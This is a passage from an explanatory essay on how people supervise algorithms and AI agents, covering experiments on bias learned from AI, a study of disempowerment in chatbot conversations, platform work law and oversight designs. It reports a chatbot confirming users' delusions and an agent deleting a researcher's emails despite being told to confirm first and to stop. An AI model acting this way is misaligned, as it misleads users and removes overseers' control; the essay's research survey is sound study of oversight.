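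Another 50 people then did the task with the network trained on human judgements. For each group of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They had called 49.9% of groups sad before working with the network. Over 300 rounds with it, they called 56.3% sad in their first answers, an effect of 0.84 standard deviations, and 61.4% in the final block of rounds. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for the same faces, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its answers.

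People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change. Glickman and Sharot misled two more groups about where the answers came from, to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their supposed source. The table shows how often people changed their own answer after a disagreement.

| Actual source of the answers | People believed it was an AI | People believed it was a person |
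|---|---|---|
| AI | 33% | 17% |
| Other people | 32% | 11% |

The label affected these immediate changes more than the source did, but both contributed to the bias that built up over time. Deferring to the network can be reasonable, since it makes sense for people to learn from an AI if they have reason to think it is better at a task.

A second experiment showed that the effect can also be beneficial. The 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right, with help from three algorithms in turn. After 30 rounds with one that overestimated by 25 points on average, people's own estimates were 2.7 points too high, compared with 0.6 at the start, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. By Glickman and Sharot's measures, the two algorithms had influenced people equally, but people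 believed that the accurate one had influenced them more. A supervisor may therefore be less aware of an algorithm's influence when the algorithm is biased, which is when she most needs to correct for it.

The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from descriptions. When asked for images of financial managers, it produced white men 85% of the time. After people looked at these images, they picked a white man as the most likely financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32% before. That share did not rise in a group that looked at abstract patterns instead.

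Glickman and Sharot used short tasks with faces, dots and pictures, not conversations, and did not test how long the effects last. Their network learned from one group of people and influenced another, but did not then learn from the people it had influenced. The experiments therefore show both halves of a loop, but not one person and one machine adapting to each other.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

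Conversations with chatbots come closer to mutual influence, because each party responds to what the other has just written. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude's consumer chatbot from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not true to her values, or her actions do not fit those values.

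Because a transcript rarely reveals a person's values, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a patient's dependence on a doctor for both information and treatment, which creates a risk but does not harm the patient if the doctor acts in her interest. They also looked for signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret or action based on a false belief.

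| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Conversations with signs of actual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot may distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot | None found |
| Action distortion | The user leaves it to decide or act in matters that involve her values | 0.018% |

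Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two were rarer, but each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

Moderate or severe potential of any kind varied widely by subject, appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and under 1% of those about software development. The risk is therefore highest on subjects where the answer can't be tested.

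In most cases the chatbot did not introduce the false belief. A typical user suspected, for example, that they were being followed, asked the chatbot to confirm it, received emphatic confirmation, and built a larger theory on it. In cases involving value judgements, users nearly always requested the verdict themselves, for example by asking whether they were in the wrong. In cases involving actions, the chatbot often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives. Some users regretted sending them and said things like "it wasn't me".

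Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up. Approval was below average where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their values, probably because many of them had come to regret it. But it stayed above average where users had adopted a false belief, since they did not know it was false.

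This weakens the user's position as a teacher, because developers often use such ratings to train chatbots. They may train a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like, and then reward the chatbot for replies the model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model with 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the replies it preferred did not make disempowering ones much more or less common.

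The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talk about cannot fully explain the increase. A change in who gives ratings might explain it, because fewer people complain as chatbots make fewer simple mistakes, and personal conversations then make up more of the sample.

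The measurements are approximate. Claude models classified the conversations, and over 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so the ratings could still differ a good deal. Two of the four authors, Sharma and McCain, worked at Anthropic, and the results cover only its chatbot. Sharma and colleagues point out that the rates of actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But asking for a moral opinion is not in itself a failure of autonomy, since a user may consult a chatbot as she would a friend and then make up her own mind.

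The analysis treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone becomes more dependent over time. The review *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes more direct evidence from Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2026. They found that sycophantic replies, which flatter or agree with the user, can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, and can increase their trust in the AI and their dependence on it. To learn whether such effects accumulate, researchers would need to follow the same people for months and assign some of them to a less agreeable chatbot.

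### Where the goal comes from

The coding agent and the chatbot put different parts of the supervisor's role at risk. The table compares a developer who delegates writing a program to the agent with a user who asks the chatbot for relationship advice.

| Function | Developer and coding agent | User and chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | She usually brings the goal, and the agent may help with the plan | She may bring only a problem, and settle on a goal during the conversation |
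| Teach | She writes instructions and corrections | She describes her situation, and the chatbot may tell her what to do |
| Monitor | She can run tests and read the code, but may not do so | She can judge the advice, but her judgement may already have shifted |
| Intervene | She can stop the agent or fix the code herself | She can disagree, ask somebody else or leave |
| Learn | She records lessons for the agent | She may adopt the chatbot's view, and her ratings may help to train later versions |

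The developer is clearly the formal supervisor, and the main risk is that she may not check the program. If she does, she can compare it with a plan she approved before the work began. A person who starts a conversation by asking a chatbot what she should do has no such record. If she ends it determined to leave her partner, the chatbot may have helped her recognise what she already wanted, or it may have created the wish. Carroll and colleagues faced the same difficulty with recommender systems in choosing which changes in preference to trust. Researchers could reduce this difficulty by asking people for their view before the chatbot gives its own, as Glickman and Sharot did with the faces.

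In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, the roles in Sheridan's diagram are nearly reversed. The chatbot writes a message and tells the user how many hours to wait before sending it. She sends it, then reports the reply and gets the next instruction. She takes the robot arm's place, while the chatbot plans, teaches and monitors through her reports. This fits Sheridan's definition better than a video feed does, because the chatbot gives occasional instructions and she acts on her own between them.

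The reversal is incomplete because the chatbot acts only when the user writes to it, cannot check whether her reports are true, and cannot keep her from leaving. She may also still choose the goal. A user who wants to win back a former partner and asks for help with every message has handed over the planning and the wording but not the goal. She hands over more if she also asks whether she should want the relationship.

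The two kinds of product also overlap. About 40% of the chatbot conversations in the sample were about software development, and most of those users presumably knew what they wanted. Coding agents, meanwhile, help to shape goals. Some developers have an agent interview them until the plan is complete, and the most common reason Claude Code stops is to offer a choice of approaches. A developer may decide what her program is for and then choose between two database designs, but the agent that listed them decided which designs she would consider.

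## What role does the organisation behind the algorithm play?

The company behind a video feed, rather than the viewer or the feed itself, chooses the feed's objective. The company also decides how often the model updates, which settings are on by default and whether the system runs at all. This suggests that the company is the real supervisor, and that the user and the algorithm are both part of the process it supervises.

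### The company as supervisor

Sheridan's five functions fit the company well. Its managers plan when they decide that the feed should increase viewing time or subscriptions. Its engineers teach the system by turning that goal into a score and choosing the training data. They monitor figures such as daily viewing time and complaints. They can intervene by changing the ranking rule, restoring an earlier version or taking the feed offline, and they learn by comparing results from groups of users who see different versions. Between interventions, the feed selects videos without human approval.

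The company also controls things that Rakova and Chowdhury's drawings leave out. How often it retrains the model affects whether the system or its users lead. It can change, for many users at once, how much the system does without approval, as Anthropic did when it made automated checks the default in Claude Code.

However, a company may not foresee or notice how its system affects an individual user. Suppose a feed has 50 million users, and the company measures their satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. A new ranking rule raises almost everyone's score by 0.1 points, but it leads one user in 1,000 to watch videos about extreme dieting late into the night, and these users' scores fall by 40 points. The average still rises by about 0.06 points (0.999 × 0.1 − 0.001 × 40), so the company would record a small improvement although 50,000 people are much worse off. If its objective is viewing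 time, the late-night viewing would also count as an improvement.

Kenton and colleagues' test for an agent is whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The company passes this test with respect to average viewing time, because it would withdraw a rule that lowered it. But if the company never looks for users like the one watching dieting videos, it would keep the rule whatever happened to them, so it fails the test with respect to her.

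No supervisor follows everything, though, and the company could build an alert for users whose satisfaction drops sharply. The company may still supervise individual cases badly, as the objection holds, but that does not mean anybody else could do it better. The viewer can close the app, but she cannot see that the same rule has harmed 49,999 other people, and she cannot change it for them.

More than one organisation may be behind an algorithm. If a bank buys a credit-scoring program, the software firm chooses how the program learns, while the bank decides which staff see the scores and how they use them. Each may assume that the other is watching for mistakes.

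### Society in the loop

Even a company that watched every user closely would have to decide whose interests count. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Iyad Rahwan argues that a single human supervisor is suited to goals that nobody disputes. For example, a pilot can supervise an autopilot alone because everyone on board wants to land safely.

Customers of a food delivery app want their meals quickly, couriers want good pay and safe routes, and pedestrians want couriers to stay off the pavement. A dispatcher who watches the software can correct a wrong address. But if she instructs it to promise delivery within 20 minutes, the customers gain while the couriers and pedestrians bear the risk. Her skill at spotting faults gives her no special authority to decide how much danger pedestrians should accept so that customers get their meals sooner.

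For algorithms with such broad effects, Rahwan says that society must agree on how to trade off conflicting values, such as security and privacy. It must also agree on who benefits and who is made worse off, as when a driverless car could protect its passengers better by putting pedestrians at more risk. He calls this "society in the loop" and defines it as a human in the loop plus a social contract. In political philosophy, a social contract is an agreement by which people accept a government's authority in return for protection of their rights. Citizens can replace the officials who govern on their behalf.

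Rahwan wants similar channels between the public and algorithms. People would need a way to state what they expect, and engineers would need to translate those expectations into something a program can follow. Somebody would then have to measure the harm to third parties, negotiate the trade-offs and check the algorithm's behaviour against the agreement. In road safety, for example, a speed limit of zero would prevent every crash but make cars useless, so regulators look for a balance that the public accepts. Software makes this harder, because a small design choice can shift risk from passengers to pedestrians without anyone having specified how much, and the balance may shift again as the software learns.

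Rahwan and his co-authors tried one such channel, an online survey about dilemmas for driverless cars, which had collected more than 30 million decisions by 2017. A survey can reveal what people expect, but it cannot settle their disagreements. If most respondents travel by car, following the majority might shift risk onto pedestrians. Rahwan's contract also includes fundamental rights, which would limit what a majority could impose, but somebody still has to enforce those rights.

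Rahwan also observes that values and technology change together. People's ideas about privacy, for example, changed as they found smartphones useful. Society's judgement may therefore move towards whatever the machines already do, as participants' judgement did in Glickman and Sharot's experiments.

### Software as the manager

Sheridan took the term "supervisory control" from the management of people and applied it to a person supervising a computer. In algorithmic management, software does the manager's job and the staff are still human. On a ride-hailing or delivery app, software offers a worker a job, sets the price, tracks the journey and collects the customer's rating. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, defines automated decision-making to include decisions about recruitment, pay, working time, promotion and the closing of accounts.

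A delivery app is the clearest case of software in a supervisor's role. It gives the courier an occasional instruction, such as to collect an order, and she deals with traffic, stairs and missing doorbells herself. The app monitors her through her phone and can intervene by giving the order to somebody else or offering her less work in future. It can therefore take away her income, whereas a video feed can only make some choices more attractive than others.

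About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, according to European Commission figures. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), a statement calling for national laws to protect these workers, draws on the organisation's research in the United States and a dozen other countries. Workers said they spent 30 to 50% of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Some said bonuses, ratings and other pressures from the algorithm had pushed them to accept unsafe work. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, found that over 40% of platform workers reported invasive surveillance, little autonomy and game-like targets, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori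 piattaforma* (2026).

These findings do not isolate the effect of the software. Human Rights Watch campaigns for the directive, and low pay could also result from low fees or too many couriers. But an algorithm could push someone into danger without ordering her to do anything. Suppose an app pays a weekly bonus of €30 to couriers who accept at least 38 of 40 orders. A courier who has already refused two is offered €5 to cross town in a storm. Refusing would cost her €35, seven times what the delivery itself pays. The company leads by committing to a rule, as the machine did in Chasnov and colleagues' third experiment, and the courier responds sensibly to that rule.

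Workers comply with the algorithm but sometimes also manipulate it. The ride-hailing drivers in Möhlmann and Zalmanson's research, for example, logged off together to push up fares. This tactic requires drivers to trust one another and have some way to communicate. It worked against the pricing software but might not work against the company, because managers who notice the pattern can change the pricing rule. The drivers would then have to work out how the new rule behaves.

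### Who takes the blame?

Organisations often respond to worries about automated decisions by having a person approve them. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argued that this person may end up protecting the system. Just as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure over which she had little control. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, attention to the operators' errors obscured how the system's design had contributed to them.

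Suppose a delivery company has a reviewer approve 400 account suspensions in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If she approves a mistaken one, the record will show that a human made the decision. But the company chose how many cases she handles, what information she sees on her screen and how the software selects the accounts.

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and found that they rely on people for oversight that the evidence suggests they cannot provide. He argues that the policies also make matters worse, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should show that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and let the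 public examine its justification. The experiments on monitoring partly support his premise, because people miss many of a machine's errors but catch more of them under some conditions.

In *Humanwashing*, Ben Wilson and colleagues compare the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a firm exaggerates how green its products are. In a control loop, instructions go back to the machine, but in everyday speech, keeping someone "in the loop" only means giving them information. A company can therefore describe an employee who only receives reports as "in the loop", and the public may think that the employee controls the machine.

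Laws can give an organisation a reason to say that its system has a human in the loop. Wilson and colleagues point out that EU data protection law attaches certain rights only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so involving a person may remove those rights, though not always. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it, even though the lender makes the final choice.

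Defenders of human review can reply that a person may catch mistakes that the software misses. Rahwan describes an adult whom a credit-scoring system rejects because somebody entered her age wrongly, which a person could notice from her photograph. He also values having someone answerable for the result.

The case for review is stronger when the affected person can request it. Suppose an app suspends 1,000 couriers, 50 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks every suspension encounters one error in every 20 cases. Now suppose she hears only appeals, and 60% of the wrongly suspended couriers appeal but only 10% of the others do. She then hears 30 justified appeals and 95 unjustified ones, so nearly one in four involves an error. She has more reason to look carefully, and each courier can supply facts that the software never had. But 20 wrongly suspended couriers never appeal, and the other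 30 may lose income while they wait.

A route of appeal is therefore worth having even if routine approval achieves little. The argument from accountability is weaker, because the threat of blame does little good if it falls on a reviewer who has 72 seconds per case and no power to change the software. Holding the company accountable would put pressure on the party that can change it, and the reviewer could still correct individual decisions.

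### What EU law requires, and of whom

Three EU laws divide the responsibility among different organisations.

| Provision | Who must act | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Providers, which develop high-risk AI systems or market them as their own | Design the system so that people can oversee it | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use those systems | Assign oversight to suitable people | Same dates |
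| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Explain what mainly determines their recommendations | Since February 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 38 | Very large online platforms and search engines | Offer recommendations without profiling | Since 2023 for the first ones designated |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 9 to 11 | Platforms that organise paid work, once national law requires it | Explain, oversee and review automated management | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

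Article 14 of the AI Act, in the copy hosted by the Emerging Technology Observatory, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Awareness may not be enough, since the students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed it. When a high-risk system identifies people from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

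Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024). The Act gives providers continuing duties that resemble a supervisor's. They must monitor their systems after sale and correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that break the rules. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will influence its later inputs.

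There is no settled way to test whether human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether the oversight works. With a checklist, an assessor could confirm that a stop button exists and that someone has been trained, but a reviewer who approves everything would still pass. In an experiment, the assessor could plant errors and count how many the reviewer catches.

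These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, education and credit, as the National Law Review explains. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The main reason the Council of the EU (2026) gives for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an older credit-scoring program without these safeguards.

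**The Digital Services Act.** An ordinary video feed is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 of that Act does not cover it. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to state in its terms the main criteria behind its recommendations, why they matter, and any options for changing them. It does not require the platform to offer options, but if there are several, users must be able to switch between them easily. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to provide at least one version of each recommender that does not profile the user. Users can then turn off much of the personalisation, though the company still designs the alternative.

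The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society, and submit to audits. The 2026 amendment makes the European Union's AI Office solely responsible for enforcing the AI Act on AI systems built into these platforms. The Office can demand explanations, inspect premises and fine companies. These powers make it a supervisor above the company, but an assessment of risks to society as a whole could still miss the one viewer in 1,000.

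The European Union's Platform Work Directive deals most directly with software that manages people. Platforms must tell workers which factors their systems take into account, how much each matters, and how the worker's own behaviour affects the decisions. Drivers would then have to guess less about how a pricing rule works. Platforms must also give workers a private channel for contacting one another, which could make it easier for them to act together.

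Only a human may suspend or close an account, or take a decision that does similar harm. This rule could create the reviewer Elish warned about, but the directive includes some protection. The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. A worker can demand an explanation and a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. If a decision has violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation, and change or abandon the system if necessary. The platform and workers' representatives must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions together at least every two years. This is a modest version of Rahwan's proposal that leaves out customers and pedestrians.

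The directive also treats supervision by the software as supervision by the company. If the facts, including any use of automated monitoring, show direction and control, courts must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The rules on explanation and human oversight also cover self-employed workers, but a ban on using the software to put "undue pressure" on people, which might apply to the courier's bonus, protects only employees.

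Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had implemented the directive by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The Commission can take late governments to court and seek fines. But a directive binds governments first, so where national law does not yet include the new rights, a courier generally cannot enforce them against a private platform and must rely on older laws for protection.

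## Which designs help a person to keep the supervisory role?

A person may have the authority to overrule a machine but lack the means to do it well. Designers have proposed aids for each of Sheridan's five functions. Their tests suggest that how much people like an aid is a poor predictor of whether it helps them.

### Calling a play

A supervisor of several machines has no time to steer each one, but she may not want to leave everything to the automation. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, Miller and Parasuraman (2007) propose that she delegate as a coach does. A team shares a book of named plays, so the coach can tell every player what to do by naming one. Delegating to machines this way requires a shared task model, which breaks each job into smaller tasks that both the supervisor and the software can refer to.

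An operator of uncrewed aircraft might call the play "search the valley", which the task model divides into flying there, covering the area, reporting and returning. She can leave all of these steps to the software, add constraints such as using only two aircraft, or draw the route herself and delegate the rest. She therefore chooses how much to delegate each time, instead of working at a level of automation fixed in advance.

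Miller and Parasuraman describe a prototype for planning the missions of such aircraft. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005) reports three experiments with a simpler version, in which people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. The participants used plays, steered the robots by hand, or did both. The results were early evidence that plays help one person manage a team of robots. But a play helps only in situations that somebody has foreseen. If no play fits, the supervisor has to steer by hand, and after months of relying on plays will have lost some of the skill to do so, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

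### Approving a plan before the agent starts

An AI agent can write a new plan for each job and wait for the user to approve it. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that works this way. Before the agent can use the instrument, a panel shows the scientist the objective, the method, which samples the agent may touch, and how many injections it may make. The plan remains a draft unless she approves it. Once she does, the agent runs the experiment without asking again, and software checks every step it submits against the approved limits.

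A software check makes a person's approval binding. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, and no separate program enforced it.

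Approval also depends on whether people can recognise a good plan. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete with an agent in a simulation. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could check and correct each action as it came, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. The researchers rated the plans from 1 to 5. The ranges in the table cover the two groups that could edit the plan.

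| Task | Agent's plan | Plan after people could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2.0 | 2.3 to 2.4 |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 to 2.9 |
| Set an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 to 4.8 |
| Book flights | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.8 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6 to 4.7 |

Editing improved the worst plan, which put two currency transactions into a step that could carry out only one, but it made all three perfect plans worse. On the three tasks with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group judged correctly whether to trust the plan, and the chance to edit did not improve this. Editing also increased mental demand and frustration.

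Even with a good plan, the agent often chose an itinerary for the trip to Japan that did not match the request. People who checked each action got the right result 22 or 23% of the time, compared with 3 to 6% for those who did not. Across all six tasks, success rates did not differ significantly between people who could both edit and check (56%) and those who could do neither (54%).

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025. A newer model would probably write fewer flawed plans, so people's edits would fix fewer errors and more often make a good plan worse. The participants also carried out tasks that the researchers had selected from an existing dataset, so they had no wishes of their own for a plan to bring out. Bringing out what a person wants may be the main use of a plan.

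Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, used more personal tasks, such as making a household budget. Each of 24 people did one spreadsheet task with an agent that started at once and another with an agent that first asked questions and proposed a plan. People answered 88 of the 99 questions. They stated 14% of their requirements only after seeing the spreadsheet when the agent planned first, and 41% when it started at once.

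Planning took longer, at 10.4 minutes on average against 8.8, and produced similar spreadsheets, but most people preferred it. Fourteen praised being able to edit the plan's steps, though only two edited them on the screen. The researchers work at Microsoft, which has since added the feature to Excel, and they acknowledge that a longer tutorial for the planning version may have influenced people's opinions. In software development, *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) leaves open whether written plans improve the code. It proposes comparing how often developers later undo changes made with and without a plan.

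### Setting rules in advance

Standing rules could spare a person from making the same decision repeatedly. Yan asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused each action, and another left the decisions to an AI model. The third group wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

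The people who wrote rules were the least protected. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 8 to 32), and 14.5 points less than the AI model. Their rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them.

The rules settled few decisions in advance, because 114 of the 140 were "ask". Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Yan describes this as a gap between having a preference and committing to it. But "ask" was often a sensible choice. In three of the four categories, the assistant had to take some actions to do its job, so "never" would have blocked wanted actions as well as unwanted ones. A narrower rule, such as "spend up to €50 at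 this shop", might have let people commit, much as the laboratory's injection limit does.

The results don't explain why the rule-writers approved more of the unrequested actions than people without rules did. Perhaps they felt that their rules had already protected them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Yan also assigned each action's categories by hand, whereas a working system would have to classify actions automatically. Yan's prototype matched human judges on the main type of action for 90% of 100 new tools.

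### Feeling what the automation is doing

When a person supervises a machine instead of steering it, she usually sees the result of each command but not the command itself. In *Embodied Supervision*, Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested whether a supervisor would monitor better if she could feel the command. She rests her hand on a joystick that moves exactly as the operator's does, but she cannot push back the way a driver can when sharing the steering with a lane-keeping system.

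The command is informative because it comes before its effect. Suppose an operator uses a joystick to set the speed of a cursor, and pushes it further the further the cursor is from the target. If u is the joystick's position, y the cursor's and r the target's, then u = K × (r − y), where K is a constant. It follows that

r = y + u/K.

If an operator always sets the joystick to K = 2 times the cursor's distance from the target, then a cursor at 10 and a joystick at 6 mean the operator must be aiming for 13. A supervisor who sees only the cursor would guess 10. In a simulation that accounted for the operator's reaction time, using the joystick command as well as the cursor position cut the typical error of such guesses by about 30%.

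A human operator then stood in for the automation. Ten people watched a cursor and three moving targets, and reported which target the operator was following.

| Information about the command | Time with the correct answer | Average delay in noticing a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds |
| Saw the joystick move | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds |
| Felt the joystick move | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds |

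Accuracy differed significantly only between feeling the joystick and seeing it, so the experiment did not establish that feeling the command is better than having no information about it. The experiment may have understated the benefit, because the operator happened to follow the targets less closely in the trials with a moving joystick. Participants said that they ignored the visible joystick or found it distracting, so an extra display can use up attention without helping. The trials lasted 90 seconds, so they also provide little evidence about monitoring a machine that fails once a year.

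### Judging before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person pause before accepting advice. Checklists in medicine and aviation are older examples. One version for AI makes a person record her own judgement before she sees the machine's, so she cannot start from its answer.

Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared forcing functions with explanations of the AI's advice. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) reports that the forcing functions reduced overreliance more than the explanations did, but that users gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chose its interface by customer satisfaction would tend to reject these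 versions.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias from the recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task alone. These five studies favour aids that make checking easy, such as a test a developer can run on an agent's code.

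Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may also protect a person only for a while. Glickman and Sharot's participants always committed first, but their answers still drifted towards the network's bias. Committing first stops a person from copying the advice on the current case, but they can still learn a bias from the advice on earlier cases.

It also takes time. If the reviewer who handles 400 account suspensions in a shift spent 30 seconds on each before seeing the software's verdict, this would take her 3 hours and 20 minutes. Her employer could instead require this step only for the most serious cases and a random sample of the rest. The sample would also show how often she and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

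### Telling a feed to stop

Many video services let viewers reject a recommendation by pressing a button. In 2022, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's buttons with more than 20,000 volunteers. The volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Pressing it sent YouTube one of several signals or none, depending on the volunteer's group. Compared with sending no signal, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, meaning those similar to a rejected video. Removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

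Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick later found a much stronger effect in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. They had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Repeatedly pressing "Not interested" removed an average of 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page but had little effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

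These findings are compatible. The automated accounts only rejected the topic, while Mozilla's volunteers went on watching videos as usual, and their other behaviour may have outweighed their use of the button. A control can therefore work for someone who uses it persistently and consistently but do little for an ordinary viewer. In a survey of 300 American adults who use YouTube, Liu, Wu and Resnick also found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed.

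A viewer can intervene more strongly by replacing the whole ranking. The social network Bluesky lets people choose among feeds that other users have built, so a user can switch objectives without leaving the service. A feed that accepts written instructions could go further, because a user could ask for "cooking lessons, no celebrity gossip", a goal that clicks cannot express. In the spreadsheet and permission experiments, which did not involve feeds, people readily answered short questions about what they wanted, seldom edited a plan, and avoided strict rules when the categories were broad. A feed that asks "Is this for learning or for fun?" may therefore get more guidance from its users than one with a long page of settings.

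### Correcting what the system has learned

The user of a feed rarely sees what the system has inferred about her. Rakova and Chowdhury propose that a recommender continuously track each user's barrier-to-exit, their proxy for how much effort it takes to get the system to recognise a changed preference. When the barrier passes a threshold in some category, the user would receive an explanation, and she could adjust the thresholds. They want people to monitor the system "and not the other way around". One reason they give is that people change in ways that their old data contradicts. They cite research by Haimson and colleagues on 283 transgender people who had transitioned while using Facebook. The research identified kinds of data that cause problems for someone separating from a past identity.

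Rakova and Chowdhury did not test the alert, and their measure would need changes before anyone could. It adds up a user's scores from the start of an exit to its end, so the total is complete only after she has left the category. A running total would give an earlier warning, but it would also rise for contented users. Someone whose horror score stays at 5 every month would reach 50 in ten months without ever wanting to leave. The service would do better to let a user say she wants less horror, then count how much she has to do before it complies.

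Adjustable thresholds have a different weakness. Unless engineers also connect them to the ranking, lowering a threshold only makes the alert appear sooner, and the user still receives the same films.

### Can a control feel real without being real?

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested how people react to a system that ignores their corrections. In the first of three experiments, 107 people reviewed photographs in which software had supposedly marked the human faces. The researchers had prepared the markings themselves, with 80% correct in every round. Some participants only said whether a marking was right, while others also redrew it. Some were told that the system would learn from their feedback between rounds, and waited 45 seconds while it appeared to update.

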